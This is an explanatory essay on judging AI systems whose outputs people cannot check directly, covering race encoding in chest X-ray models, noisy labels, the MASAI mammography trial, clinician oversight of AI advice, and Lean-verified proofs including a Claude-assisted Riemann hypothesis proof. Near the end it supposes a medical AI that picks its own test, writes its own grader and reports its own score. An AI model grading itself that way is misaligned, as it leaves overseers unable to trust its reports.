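Later work found that AI can identify race from X-rays partly because of how hospitals take and process the images. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) summarises this research and reports that technical settings, such as the position from which the X-ray is taken, contribute a good deal. *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray* (Burns, Zaiman and colleagues, 2023) found that race could be identified just from how many pixels had each shade of grey, without using their positions.

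A network trained to find disease might use race as a shortcut. For instance, if pneumonia were more common among Black patients in the training data, the network could raise its estimate of pneumonia risk for every Black patient. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari et al., 2021) found that X-ray models were more likely to miss disease in women, Black and Hispanic patients, patients under 20, and those with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes.

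However, a network's ability to learn race does not show that a diagnostic network uses it. According to Sutariya and Petersen, diagnostic gaps between racial groups tend to disappear once researchers account for differences in age, sex and disease. They also trained a network to diagnose disease and tested how well a second classifier could predict race from its internal features. The AUC was 0.62 on X-rays from another hospital, far below what networks trained to predict race achieve. Cropping the images to the lungs reduced this to 0.59 with almost no loss of diagnostic performance. But cropping narrowed the average diagnostic gap between racial groups only from 0.078 to 0.068, and on X-rays from the original hospital the gap grew slightly.

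The networks' predictions of sex and race were easy to score because patients had reported both. But nobody could tell from the scores how the networks predicted them correctly, or whether a diagnostic network was also inferring sex or race without anyone noticing.

### How human labels limit a measured score

Even a patient's record can be wrong. For one test photograph in Korot and colleagues' study, the patient's reported sex differed from their genetic sex. The network's answer matched the genetic sex but counted as an error.

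One such case hardly matters, but labels that come from doctors' readings contain many more mistakes. Suppose that doctors label scans as showing a disease or not, and are right 90% of the time. An AI system is right 98% of the time, and its errors are independent of theirs. The two agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.884

The system scores 88.4% against these labels, although its true accuracy is 98%. A perfect system would score only 90%, because 10% of the labels are wrong. A reader whose mistakes exactly matched the errors in the labels would score 100%.

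| Reader | True accuracy | Score against the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect system | 100% | 90% |
| AI system with independent errors | 98% | 88.4% |
| Another doctor with independent errors | 90% | 82% |
| Reader who shares all the labels' errors | 90% | 100% |

The AI system still scores higher than a doctor whose errors are independent of the labels' errors, so imperfect labels do not always hide an advantage. They are most misleading when the doctor or AI system being tested shares their errors. Doctors who learned from the same textbooks may overlook the same early signs, and a network trained on their labels may overlook them too. Its score would then rise as its answers became more like the doctors', even where the doctors were wrong.

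The disagreements are more informative than the score. In 1,000 scans, the system and the labels would disagree on 116, and the system would be right about 98 of these. A developer who assumed the labels were correct would count all 116 as the system's failures, and might even retrain it to match the labels.

Using several doctors helps if their errors are independent. If three such doctors were each right 90% of the time, their majority verdict would be right 97.2% of the time, and the system's score would rise to 95.3%. But if all three overlook the same sign, the panel will be no better than any one of them.

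#### Labels and outcomes

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by scoring a system against what later happens to patients. If a radiologist calls a mammogram clear and the patient develops a tumour in the same place a year later, the reading was probably wrong, even if many colleagues agreed with it. A biopsy gives an answer sooner, because a pathologist examines the tissue directly.

Outcomes are also an imperfect standard for judging medical AI. Doctors normally take biopsies only from patients they already suspect have cancer, so biopsies reveal little about the cancers that everyone missed. A pathologist's diagnosis is also a human judgement, though it is based on better evidence. A tumour that appears two years after a scan may not have been visible on that scan.

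Survival matters most to patients but is the hardest outcome to interpret. It depends on treatment as well as diagnosis, and it can appear to improve even when patients live no longer. Suppose a woman would die of cancer at 70 whatever her doctors did. If they find the tumour when she is 66 instead of 68, she survives four years after diagnosis instead of two, but still dies at 70. To find out whether earlier diagnosis helps, researchers need to compare deaths in similar groups of people with and without it.

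### Testing AI the way medicine tests drugs

Medicine already has a method for comparing treatments without knowing how they work, the randomised trial. Researchers assign patients to treatments by chance, so the groups are similar on average, even in ways nobody has measured. If one group then does better by more than chance would explain, the treatment is probably responsible.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London defended opaque medical AI by comparing it with existing medical knowledge, much of which he described as "atheoretic, associationist, and opaque". Doctors often know that a treatment works without having a theory that explains why. For example, they have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades, though its mechanism remains uncertain. They rely on careful testing of such treatments, and London argued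 that they should hold AI to the same standard. Requiring a diagnostic system to be explainable would set a higher bar than doctors set for many of their drugs.

London's argument is a persuasive reply to anyone who thinks that opacity alone should rule a system out, but it gives less guidance about which tests would be enough. In *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, Ratti and Zuchowski conclude that the comparison with drugs can suggest how to test AI but cannot guarantee that the same tests will work. Experience has shown that drug trials succeed despite the opacity of drugs, but the fact that AI is also opaque doesn't prove that trials will succeed there too.

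#### What a drug trial establishes

A drug trial also establishes the conditions under which a drug works. Ratti and Zuchowski draw on earlier work by London and Jonathan Kimmelman, who argued that a molecule is not a treatment by itself, because it helps only at certain doses, on a certain schedule and in certain patients. Kimmelman and London call the full set of conditions an *intervention ensemble*. Researchers vary the conditions gradually until they know which give the best balance of benefit and risk, and where the drug stops being useful. A doctor can then judge whether a new patient is similar enough to those in the trials.

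Ratti and Zuchowski propose an equivalent for AI, the *learning ensemble*. It would record how developers measured a system's performance, what they intended it to do, and the conditions in which they built and tested it, including who operates it, what hardware it runs on, and where its data came from. The intended use matters because a system that performs well as a source of advice may not be safe as the sole basis for a decision.

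This record is useful, but doctors may find it harder to apply than a drug label. They can compare a patient's age, kidney function and other medicines with those of the participants in a drug trial because they have some idea which differences matter, but they may have no idea which differences affect a neural network. Before the research on race and X-rays, few radiologists would have thought to check whether two hospitals' images had the same distribution of grey levels.

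#### Irrelevant cues and changing conditions

A medical AI may rely on a shortcut, such as a label printed on one hospital's scans. Ratti and Zuchowski point out that people usually discover shortcuts only when the system begins to make mistakes. A randomised trial in the same hospital might not reveal the problem, because randomisation makes the groups within a trial comparable but doesn't make the trial resemble other hospitals.

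Conditions can also change after a successful trial. Ratti and Zuchowski discuss a system that learns to diagnose COVID-19 from symptoms such as fever and loss of smell. As the virus mutates, those symptoms become less typical and the system becomes less accurate. Doctors who knew which symptoms it used could anticipate this, but with an opaque system they may not notice the problem until it makes errors. Changes in equipment can also reduce a system's accuracy.

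Updates also complicate validation. A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, but developers can retrain a network at any time, and a trial of the old version is only indirect evidence about the new one.

Hospitals can test a system on their own patients before they use it and monitor it afterwards. MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* reports that Haoran Zhang, one of the researchers, advises hospitals with enough data to train models on their own patients. This would reduce the mismatch between hospitals, though many small hospitals have too few patients to do it.

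### The MASAI mammography trial

The best example of testing medical AI the way drugs are tested is MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's main results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening or screening with AI support.

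In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software marked suspicious areas and gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. Because radiologists still read every scan, the trial tested a way of combining AI with radiologists, and its results do not show how well the software would perform alone.

The main measure was the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. These include tumours that screening missed and others that grew quickly afterwards. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI support and 1.76 per 1,000 without it.

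Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 12% fewer interval cancers with AI support, 82 compared with 93. The count is correct, but it does not establish that AI support caused a reduction. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are reasonably compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. If the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 41% of the time.

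The researchers had designed the trial to test *non-inferiority* instead. They decided beforehand how much worse the AI-supported method could be and still be acceptable, then tried to rule out anything worse. The limit was 20% and the upper end of the confidence interval was 18%, so the method passed fairly narrowly. A trial would need at least 570,000 women to confirm a real reduction of 12% at similar cancer rates.

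#### More cancers found

Other results favoured AI support more clearly. Screening found 80.5% of all cancers (those found at screening plus interval cancers) in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group, a statistically significant difference. Radiologists correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. According to Lund University, AI support also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

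Based on the percentages, screening found about 76 more cancers in the AI group than in the control group (338 versus 262), but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Because the researchers assigned the women at random, both groups should have had about the same number of cancers at the start. Unless the difference is due to chance, most of the extra cancers must be ones that would otherwise have been found at the next screening round or later, or never.

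Finding a tumour earlier could save a woman's life if it is dangerous, but leads to unnecessary treatment if it would never have harmed her. Lund University reports that most of the additional cancers were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes, which could be of either kind. Longer follow-up, ideally including data on deaths, would help to show how many were of each kind.

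MASAI still provides much better evidence than a high score against radiologists' labels. Its main measure did not depend on whether radiologists agreed with the software, and it showed that a hospital can drop many second readings without a large increase in missed cancers. A health service short of radiologists has good reason to adopt the method even if the 12% reduction was due to chance.

### Microsoft's simulated patients

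Trials as large as MASAI are rare, and researchers more often test diagnostic AI on past or simulated cases. In October 2026 Microsoft published one such study in *Science*. Its system, MAI-DxO, uses language models to simulate a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, choose tests and challenge each other before settling on an answer. Lapid (2026) reports in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* that MAI-DxO was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases.

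The earlier preprint, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), describes the test, which turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive puzzles. A doctor or an AI system starts with a short description of the patient, then asks questions or orders tests. A separate language model holds the full case and reveals each finding only on request. The cost of the tests is also added up, so a system cannot gain an advantage by ordering everything.

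박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, gives the main results:

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard journal cases | 83% | 36% with reference materials, 22% without |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The advantage is large, and the emergency cases show that it isn't limited to unusual illnesses. The comparison on journal cases depends on what help the physicians had, since reference materials raised their accuracy by 14 percentage points. The physicians were generalists, and 박 cites a criticism by the technology site TechCrunch that specialists or teams would normally handle such difficult cases. The study therefore shows that the system can outperform a generalist working alone, but not that it can outperform a good hospital.

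Simulated cases are also tidier than patients. Someone has already written down the relevant findings in medical language, while a doctor in a clinic has to notice that a patient is confused, or that the patient's account of the pain keeps changing. Journals choose unusual cases with known answers. A system that tends to suggest rare diseases will do well on them, but might order needless tests for the many patients who have nothing seriously wrong. An important strength of the simulation is that doctors usually established the diagnoses in these journal cases with tests or tissue samples that were not available at the start, so the label ceiling is probably high.

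Evidence from real patients' records is more mixed. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes another *Science* study, published in April 2026, in which researchers from Harvard and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston tested an OpenAI model on the records of actual emergency patients at three points, from arrival to admission. allenlimd's *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* reports that the model was right in 67% of cases on arrival, compared with 50% to 55% for two experienced physicians. By admission, when more information was available, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

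In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, the computer scientist Gustavo Carneiro pointed out that the model was giving second opinions from records, not making real-time decisions about patients. A model that gives the correct final diagnosis can also be weak at earlier steps. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports a test of 21 language models on 29 standard cases. All of them reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time but were poor at listing the other conditions a doctor should consider. This list matters most early on, when a doctor must decide which dangerous conditions to rule out first.

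Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess, which can show whether the system's advantage holds when records are incomplete and conversations are hurried. To show that patients benefit, researchers will also need to measure what happens after the diagnosis, as the MASAI researchers did.

### Reviewing advice from better software

US law gives clinicians a role in checking the advice of some medical software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much medical software as a device, so its makers must usually provide evidence that it is safe and effective. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports clinicians' decisions from these rules. Among other conditions, the software must allow a health professional to "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

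The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, so mammography systems like the one in MASAI need FDA review however clear their explanations are. According to MIT, the FDA had approved 882 AI-enabled devices by May 2024, 671 of them for radiology. A program that reads written notes and suggests a diagnosis is closer to what Congress meant to exempt.

The FDA's January 2026 guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, keeps the requirement for independent review. It asks developers to describe in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, what data they used and how they validated the software. The guidance is more permissive than the previous version about software that offers a single recommendation. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other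 conditions.

The rule makes good sense for a program that applies a published guideline, because a doctor can read the guideline, check the patient's details and see whether the recommendation follows. With a large neural network, a general description of the method and its test results may help a doctor decide whether to trust the software overall, but the doctor cannot tell from them whether a particular recommendation is correct.

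#### When the reviewer is less accurate

Suppose the software is right 98% of the time about a yes-or-no diagnosis, the doctor is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will disagree about 116 patients in every 1,000. The software will be right in 98 of those cases and the doctor in 18.

A doctor who always overrides the software will bring accuracy back down to 90%. Review improves on the software only if the doctor corrects more mistakes than they introduce. A doctor who catches all 18 of the software's errors must reject its correct advice for fewer than 18 of the other 98 patients, and one who catches only nine must reject it for fewer than nine. Doctors therefore need more than the fact that they disagree with the software to tell its errors from its correct advice.

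Experiments suggest that doctors find it difficult to judge when to trust AI advice, and that they sometimes accept wrong advice and sometimes reject correct advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%. Many followed the bad advice even though they could examine the images themselves.

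Doctors also underuse good advice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists an AI system's predictions for chest X-rays. The predictions did not reliably improve their diagnoses, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight relative to their own opinions. The radiologists also treated the predictions as independent evidence, although their own opinions and the AI's predictions were often based on the same features of the image. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless doctors can overcome these habits, it is usually better to assign a case to either a doctor or the AI than to a doctor with AI help.

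*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) found a similar problem with written cases. Access to GPT-4, a language model that newer systems have since surpassed, hardly improved doctors' diagnoses. Doctors who could consult it scored 76%, compared with 74% for doctors who used only conventional resources. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without access to it.

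The doctors in these experiments were mostly unfamiliar with the tools, so training may help. But asking doctors to be more sceptical could replace one type of error with the other. To know *when* to be sceptical, they need evidence about where a system tends to fail.

#### What clinicians can still check

Doctors may contribute most by checking for problems that the software has no information about. Without being better diagnosticians than the software, they can notice that a record belongs to another patient, that a blood sample was contaminated, or that the patient has a condition absent from the software's test data. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists' diagnoses improved when they had the patient's history, which the AI system had not used.

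Hospitals can also arrange the work so that doctors do not have to judge every recommendation from scratch. The MASAI software selected the mammograms most likely to need a second radiologist. This resembles Agarwal and colleagues' proposal to divide cases, although at least one person still read every mammogram. The safety of the MASAI arrangement depended less on whether a radiologist could explain each risk score than on whether the whole arrangement missed more cancers.

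A legal requirement for independent review may still be useful, because it encourages developers to disclose their data and test results. But if regulators treat a doctor's signature as proof that someone has checked the diagnosis, they may exempt software whose errors the doctor is unlikely to find. When software is much better than its users, a good trial would protect patients more than giving those users a chance to disagree with it.

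### Whether to trust a reliable black box

A good trial might justify believing a diagnosis that a doctor cannot check. The philosophers Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma defend this view in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021), which applies computational reliabilism to medicine. They doubt that making algorithms more transparent would settle whether doctors should trust them, because if a second algorithm explains the first, doctors need a reason to trust the second.

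Durán and Jongsma think a doctor needs reliable evidence to be justified in acting on an algorithm's result, but that such evidence is not sufficient. The doctor also has to consider what would be good for the patient.

Carissa Véliz and colleagues replied in *We Might Be Afraid of Black-Box Algorithms* (2021) that some of the argument was compelling, but that there were still reasons to fear such algorithms, both because of limits on what people can know about them and because of their ethical consequences. The research on X-rays illustrates the first concern. A hospital could have collected excellent evidence that a network was reliable overall, but never compared its performance between racial groups because no one suspected that it might be detecting race.

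This concern does not refute reliabilism, since a hospital that finds a gap between groups has learned something about reliability. But it does show that transparency and reliability are more closely related than they first appear. Even partly understanding how a network works can help people choose which tests to run, which is one reason to develop methods for explaining medical models.

Joshua Hatherley raised a different objection in *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* (2020). Hatherley accepts that AI systems can be reliable and that people can rely on them, but denies that people can *trust* them. A patient may feel betrayed by a surgeon who cut corners, but it would be odd to feel betrayed by a faulty scanner. Hatherley fears that trust between patients and doctors will suffer if patients have to depend on AI for medical decisions.

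Part of this disagreement is about the word "trust". Durán and Jongsma mainly ask whether doctors have good reason to believe a result, and Hatherley's distinction allows that they might. But the objection is also right that patients want someone to take responsibility for their care, and that accuracy cannot replace this. A doctor who can only report that the software is usually right may struggle to take that responsibility.

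Durán and Jongsma also published a response to their commentators in 2021. Their original paper's distinction between believing a result and acting on it already answers part of both objections, because it leaves the doctor responsible for the decision and allows for concerns about fairness that remain even when a result is reliable. But a hospital cannot use this distinction to find a group of patients for whom the algorithm works badly.

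The distinction is especially useful when software is better than doctors at detecting disease. Suppose a reliable system finds a small tumour in an 85-year-old woman's breast. Her doctor may have every reason to believe the tumour is there, and no way to improve on the system's reading. The doctor and patient still have to decide whether surgery is worthwhile, given her other illnesses, her life expectancy, and how she feels about the risks of treatment.

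## Mathematical proofs checked by computer

Proof checking is the clearest case of delegated evaluation, where a machine does the checking. Finding a proof may take decades, but once somebody has written it out in full, a fairly simple program can tell whether each step follows from earlier ones by a rule of logic. In contrast, a doctor who doubts a diagnosis from software that reads scans better than any colleague has no simple way to check it.

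### The four-colour theorem

In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem. According to this theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two countries with a common border have the same colour. Theirs was the first famous proof that relied on a computer, and mathematicians had to decide whether to accept it.

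Appel and Haken supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest such map. If one of its countries had only three neighbours, they could remove that country, colour the smaller map with four colours, and put the country back in a colour that none of its neighbours had. The map would then need only four colours, so the smallest counterexample cannot contain a country with three neighbours. Mathematicians call an arrangement that can be ruled out in this way *reducible*. Appel and Haken listed more than 1,400 larger arrangements and showed, mostly by hand, that a smallest counterexample would have to contain at least one of them. They then used more than 1,000 hours of computer time to confirm that every one was reducible, so no counterexample could exist.

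Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem was a new kind of proof. He held that traditional proofs are convincing, surveyable (a person can go through every step) and possible to write out in a formal language. The four-colour proof was convincing and presumably formalisable, but it was not surveyable. Mathematicians accepted the steps they had not seen because they believed the computer had worked properly, and that belief rested on physics, engineering and experience with computers. Tymoczko concluded that they knew the theorem partly through a kind of experiment, which made mathematics partly empirical.

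Tymoczko compared mathematicians who rely on computers with an imaginary community of Martian mathematicians who revere a genius called Simon. When Simon's proofs become too long for anyone else to follow, the others start to accept results simply because Simon has vouched for them. He thought that an appeal to a computer had the same form as an appeal to Simon. People have much better evidence that computers are reliable, but it is the same sort of evidence they have that a good instrument is reliable.

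Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveyability is not part of what makes something a proof. Surveying is how people check whether something is a proof, and they can use a computer for this just as they use pencil and paper. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued in the same year that mathematics had always depended on experience. Someone who relies on a long hand calculation assumes that the person who did it made no slips, and that assumption is empirical too.

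The history of the theorem supports these replies, because it shows that a surveyable proof can be wrong. Anyone could survey the proof that Alfred Kempe published in 1879, but eleven years passed before Percy Heawood found the mistake in it. After Appel and Haken published their proof, a student in Germany found an error in the part they had worked out by hand, and they corrected it. But Tymoczko was right that the grounds for belief had changed. Someone who doubted the computer's part of the 1976 proof had to write another program to check it, rather than think through the argument as Heawood had done with Kempe's.

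Later work reduced what people had to take on trust. In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas found a simpler proof with 633 arrangements, though it still needed a computer. In 2005 Georges Gonthier, working with Benjamin Werner, completed a version in Coq. Coq is a *proof assistant*, software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Gonthier used it to prove that the program for testing the arrangements was correct. Mathematicians then had to trust the core of Coq, which other people had used for many unrelated proofs, instead of a program written specially for this theorem.

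Referees spent years on Thomas Hales's 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, and reported that they were 99% certain it was right but could not certify all of it. This gave Hales a personal reason to want the proof checked by computer. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal version took about 20 years of human work and ran to some 500,000 lines.

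### How a proof assistant works

A user of a proof assistant gives it a formal statement of a theorem and a formal proof. Here are both in Lean, the proof assistant most popular with mathematicians. The theorem is that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem even_sum (m n a b : Nat) (hm : m = 2 * a) (hn : n = 2 * b) :
    m + n = 2 * (a + b) := by
  rw [hm, hn, Nat.mul_add]
```

The first line names the theorem, introduces four natural numbers, and makes two assumptions: *m* is twice *a*, and *n* is twice *b*. The labels `hm` and `hn` allow the proof to refer to these assumptions. The second line contains the claim, that *m* + *n* is twice a natural number. The last line is the proof. It tells Lean to rewrite the claim three times, using the two assumptions and then a theorem from Lean's library about multiplying out brackets:

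| Rewrite with | What remains to be proved |
|---|---|
| (start) | m + n = 2(a + b) |
| `hm` | 2a + n = 2(a + b) |
| `hn` | 2a + 2b = 2(a + b) |
| `Nat.mul_add` | 2a + 2b = 2a + 2b |

The two sides are now identical, so nothing remains to be proved. Lean turns these instructions into a complete record of the inferences and passes it to a small program called the *kernel*. The kernel checks that each inference follows one of a fixed set of logical rules, and rejects the proof if any does not. Most of Lean's code only helps people write proofs, so a mistake in that code should not lead the kernel to accept a false theorem.

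It also makes no difference who wrote the proof. If an AI system produced 999 faulty proofs for every good one, its unchecked theorems would be useless, but a sound kernel would reject the faulty proofs and accept the good one. People judge a weather model by its record because they have to act on a forecast before they can check it. They can check each formal proof before relying on its result, so the AI system's record hardly matters.

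Until recently, few mathematicians could take advantage of this, because formalising a proof took so much work. AI systems have largely removed that obstacle. Hales reports that in September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which its AI had generated in 11 days.

### What people still have to judge

#### The statement

A kernel can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but somebody has to judge whether that statement means what mathematicians intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post, gives a simple example. Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers and *n* is at least 3. Someone might write this in Lean for all natural numbers, forgetting that Lean counts 0 as one of them. The statement would compile but be false, because 0³ + 0³ =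 0³.

That mistake would do little harm, since nobody could prove the false statement. A statement that is true but much weaker than the intended one is more dangerous, because a proof of it would pass every check. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with theorems in Lean. Xena found that for around 38 of these, the Lean code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so.

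A statement may also depend on many definitions. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. According to Xena, the theorem's meaning depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and nobody was known to have checked them all carefully. Xena considers the existence of the proof the best evidence that the definitions are right. The proof is evidence against many errors, since a wrongly defined group would probably make the list incomplete and the theorem unprovable. But the proof would not expose a definition that covered groups it should have left out, because that would make the theorem easier to prove.

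#### The axioms

Every proof starts from axioms, which people accept without proof. Lean can list the axioms that a theorem depends on, and most of its mathematics uses only three:

- *Propositional extensionality*: two statements are equal if each implies the other.
- *Choice*: a proof may pick an element from any collection that is not empty, without giving a rule for picking it.
- *Quotient soundness*: a proof may treat related objects as one, much as people treat 1/2 and 2/4 as the same number.

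Lean users can add another axiom, including the claim they want to prove. They can also write `sorry` in place of a missing proof. *The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025) describes `sorry` as a universal proof, because Lean then treats any goal as finished. Added axioms and `sorry` are both easy to detect because they appear in the list of axioms.

#### The kernel, compiler and hardware

A mistake in the kernel is harder to detect. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, but de Moura (2026), who created Lean, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel had failed to check part of an unusual type of definition. This made it possible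 to prove a contradiction, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction.

The disproof also passed nanoda, Chris Bailey's separate checker, written in another programming language. The version used was a week old and had an unrelated bug, which Bailey's project had since fixed. Paulson (2026), a developer of the rival proof assistant Isabelle, argued in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that independent checkers add little. Paulson knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed, and compared using them to towing a spare car everywhere, only for it to break down along with the first.

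De Moura supplied counterexamples two days later. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to search Lean's kernel for other mistakes, and nanoda caught every one that the search found. Paulson's other objection has held up better. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for things that some other proof assistants derive from a few basic axioms, which gives programmers more places to make mistakes. Lean's developers have since begun work on simpler kernels.

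Checkers with a common origin can share bugs. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean's kernel because its author had copied the kernel's handling of these definitions. Agreement between the two was therefore weak evidence, like agreement between simulations that start from the same mistaken data.

Programmers have since proved a checker correct. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes the origins of this checker, con-leche. The proof shows that con-leche will never accept a false theorem, assuming that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is free of contradictions. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) points out that con-leche could still go wrong if there were a bug in the compiler, which turns its code into machine instructions. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, with a proof that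 the translation follows the same algorithm. A compiler bug would now have to affect both versions in the same way to go unnoticed.

Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is correct, so the argument is slightly circular. But a false proof would now have to pass both the official kernel and con-leche, and con-leche's proof of correctness would have to be wrong. Hardware faults are easier to guard against by running the check on several machines, because a cosmic ray is very unlikely to corrupt the same calculation on all of them.

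### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

All of these safeguards came into use in November 2026. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2<sup>s</sup> + 1/3<sup>s</sup> + 1/4<sup>s</sup> + …

Here *s* is a complex number, which has a real and an imaginary part. The sum has a finite value only if the real part is greater than 1, but mathematicians have a standard way to extend the function to every other *s* except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann hypothesized that the real part of *s* is 1/2 at all its other zeros. These zeros determine how much the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that thousands of published results assume the hypothesis.

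On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude, the company's AI, over about six weeks. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alpöge's account of the work in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge reports combining two ideas in a simpler setting and guiding Claude to a similar situation for the real problem, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

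*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) outlines the argument, which first establishes an upper limit on certain sums over the prime numbers. Nearly all the difficulty is in this step. If the zeta function had a zero whose real part was greater than 1/2, these sums would exceed the limit, so there is no such zero. By a known symmetry, any zero with a real part between 0 and 1/2 would have a partner with a real part greater than 1/2, so there are no zeros in that range either.

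Alpöge published a four-page note and 175,187 files of Lean code, but no conventional paper. According to Maier, a prose version drafted with Claude had exceeded 250,000 pages, and Alpöge had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. The code had about 17 million lines and no explanatory comments. Reading it at one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would take about 16 years.

### What the certification checked

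The Lean community certified the proof the next day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, sets out four criteria, and the proof met all of them. Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics and has more than 700 contributors.

| Criterion | How people checked it | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| The formal statement is correct | Experts in Lean and number theory examined Mathlib's definition | Proving something other than the Riemann hypothesis |
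| The code compiles | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same proof file | Missing or broken parts |
| The code proves that statement | Two independent programs compared its theorem with Mathlib's statement | Altered definitions |
| The proof is valid | Lean's kernel and several other checkers examined the proof file | Faulty inferences and bugs in any one checker |

Only the first criterion required people to exercise mathematical judgement, and they had very little to read. In ordinary notation, Mathlib's statement is:

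For every complex number *s*, if ζ(*s*) = 0, *s* is not −2, −4, −6, …, and *s* ≠ 1, then the real part of *s* is 1/2.

Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe the work behind this statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. They wrote the statement before the proof existed, so nobody could have adapted it to suit the proof. It still took care to get right. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* relates that Loeffler's first version left out the condition *s* ≠ 1. The zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one by convention. Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the danger. If the assigned value had been 0, 1 would have counted as a zero with the wrong real part, and the formal statement would have been false. The assigned value is about −0.977, so the missing condition would have made no difference,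 but no kernel would have detected the omission.

The short statement also relies on Mathlib's definition of the zeta function. A dishonest or careless author could have supplied an altered copy of Mathlib that defined "zeta" as a function for which the statement is easier to prove. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, ruled this out by confirming that the Mathlib files matched the official ones byte for byte. Sutherland also found that the proof depended only on Lean's three standard axioms.

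The checkers worked from an exported file of about 62 gigabytes that contained the proof as plain data, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere. Nanoda took 28 minutes to accept the proof, and con-leche took just over three minutes. Older copies of con-leche and its Rust version did not process the file because they did not support one type of definition in it. Sutherland recorded this as no verdict rather than a rejection. No checker found an error.

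Claude helped find the proof and wrote con-leche under Breitner's supervision, and Sutherland ran the checks with a programming tool based on Claude. If a medical AI had chosen its own test, written the marking program and reported its own score, few people would accept the result. Claude's involvement is much safer here because people wrote Lean's official kernel and nanoda, and because anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the checks without Claude. Dozens of people compiled the code themselves.

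#### The shorter version

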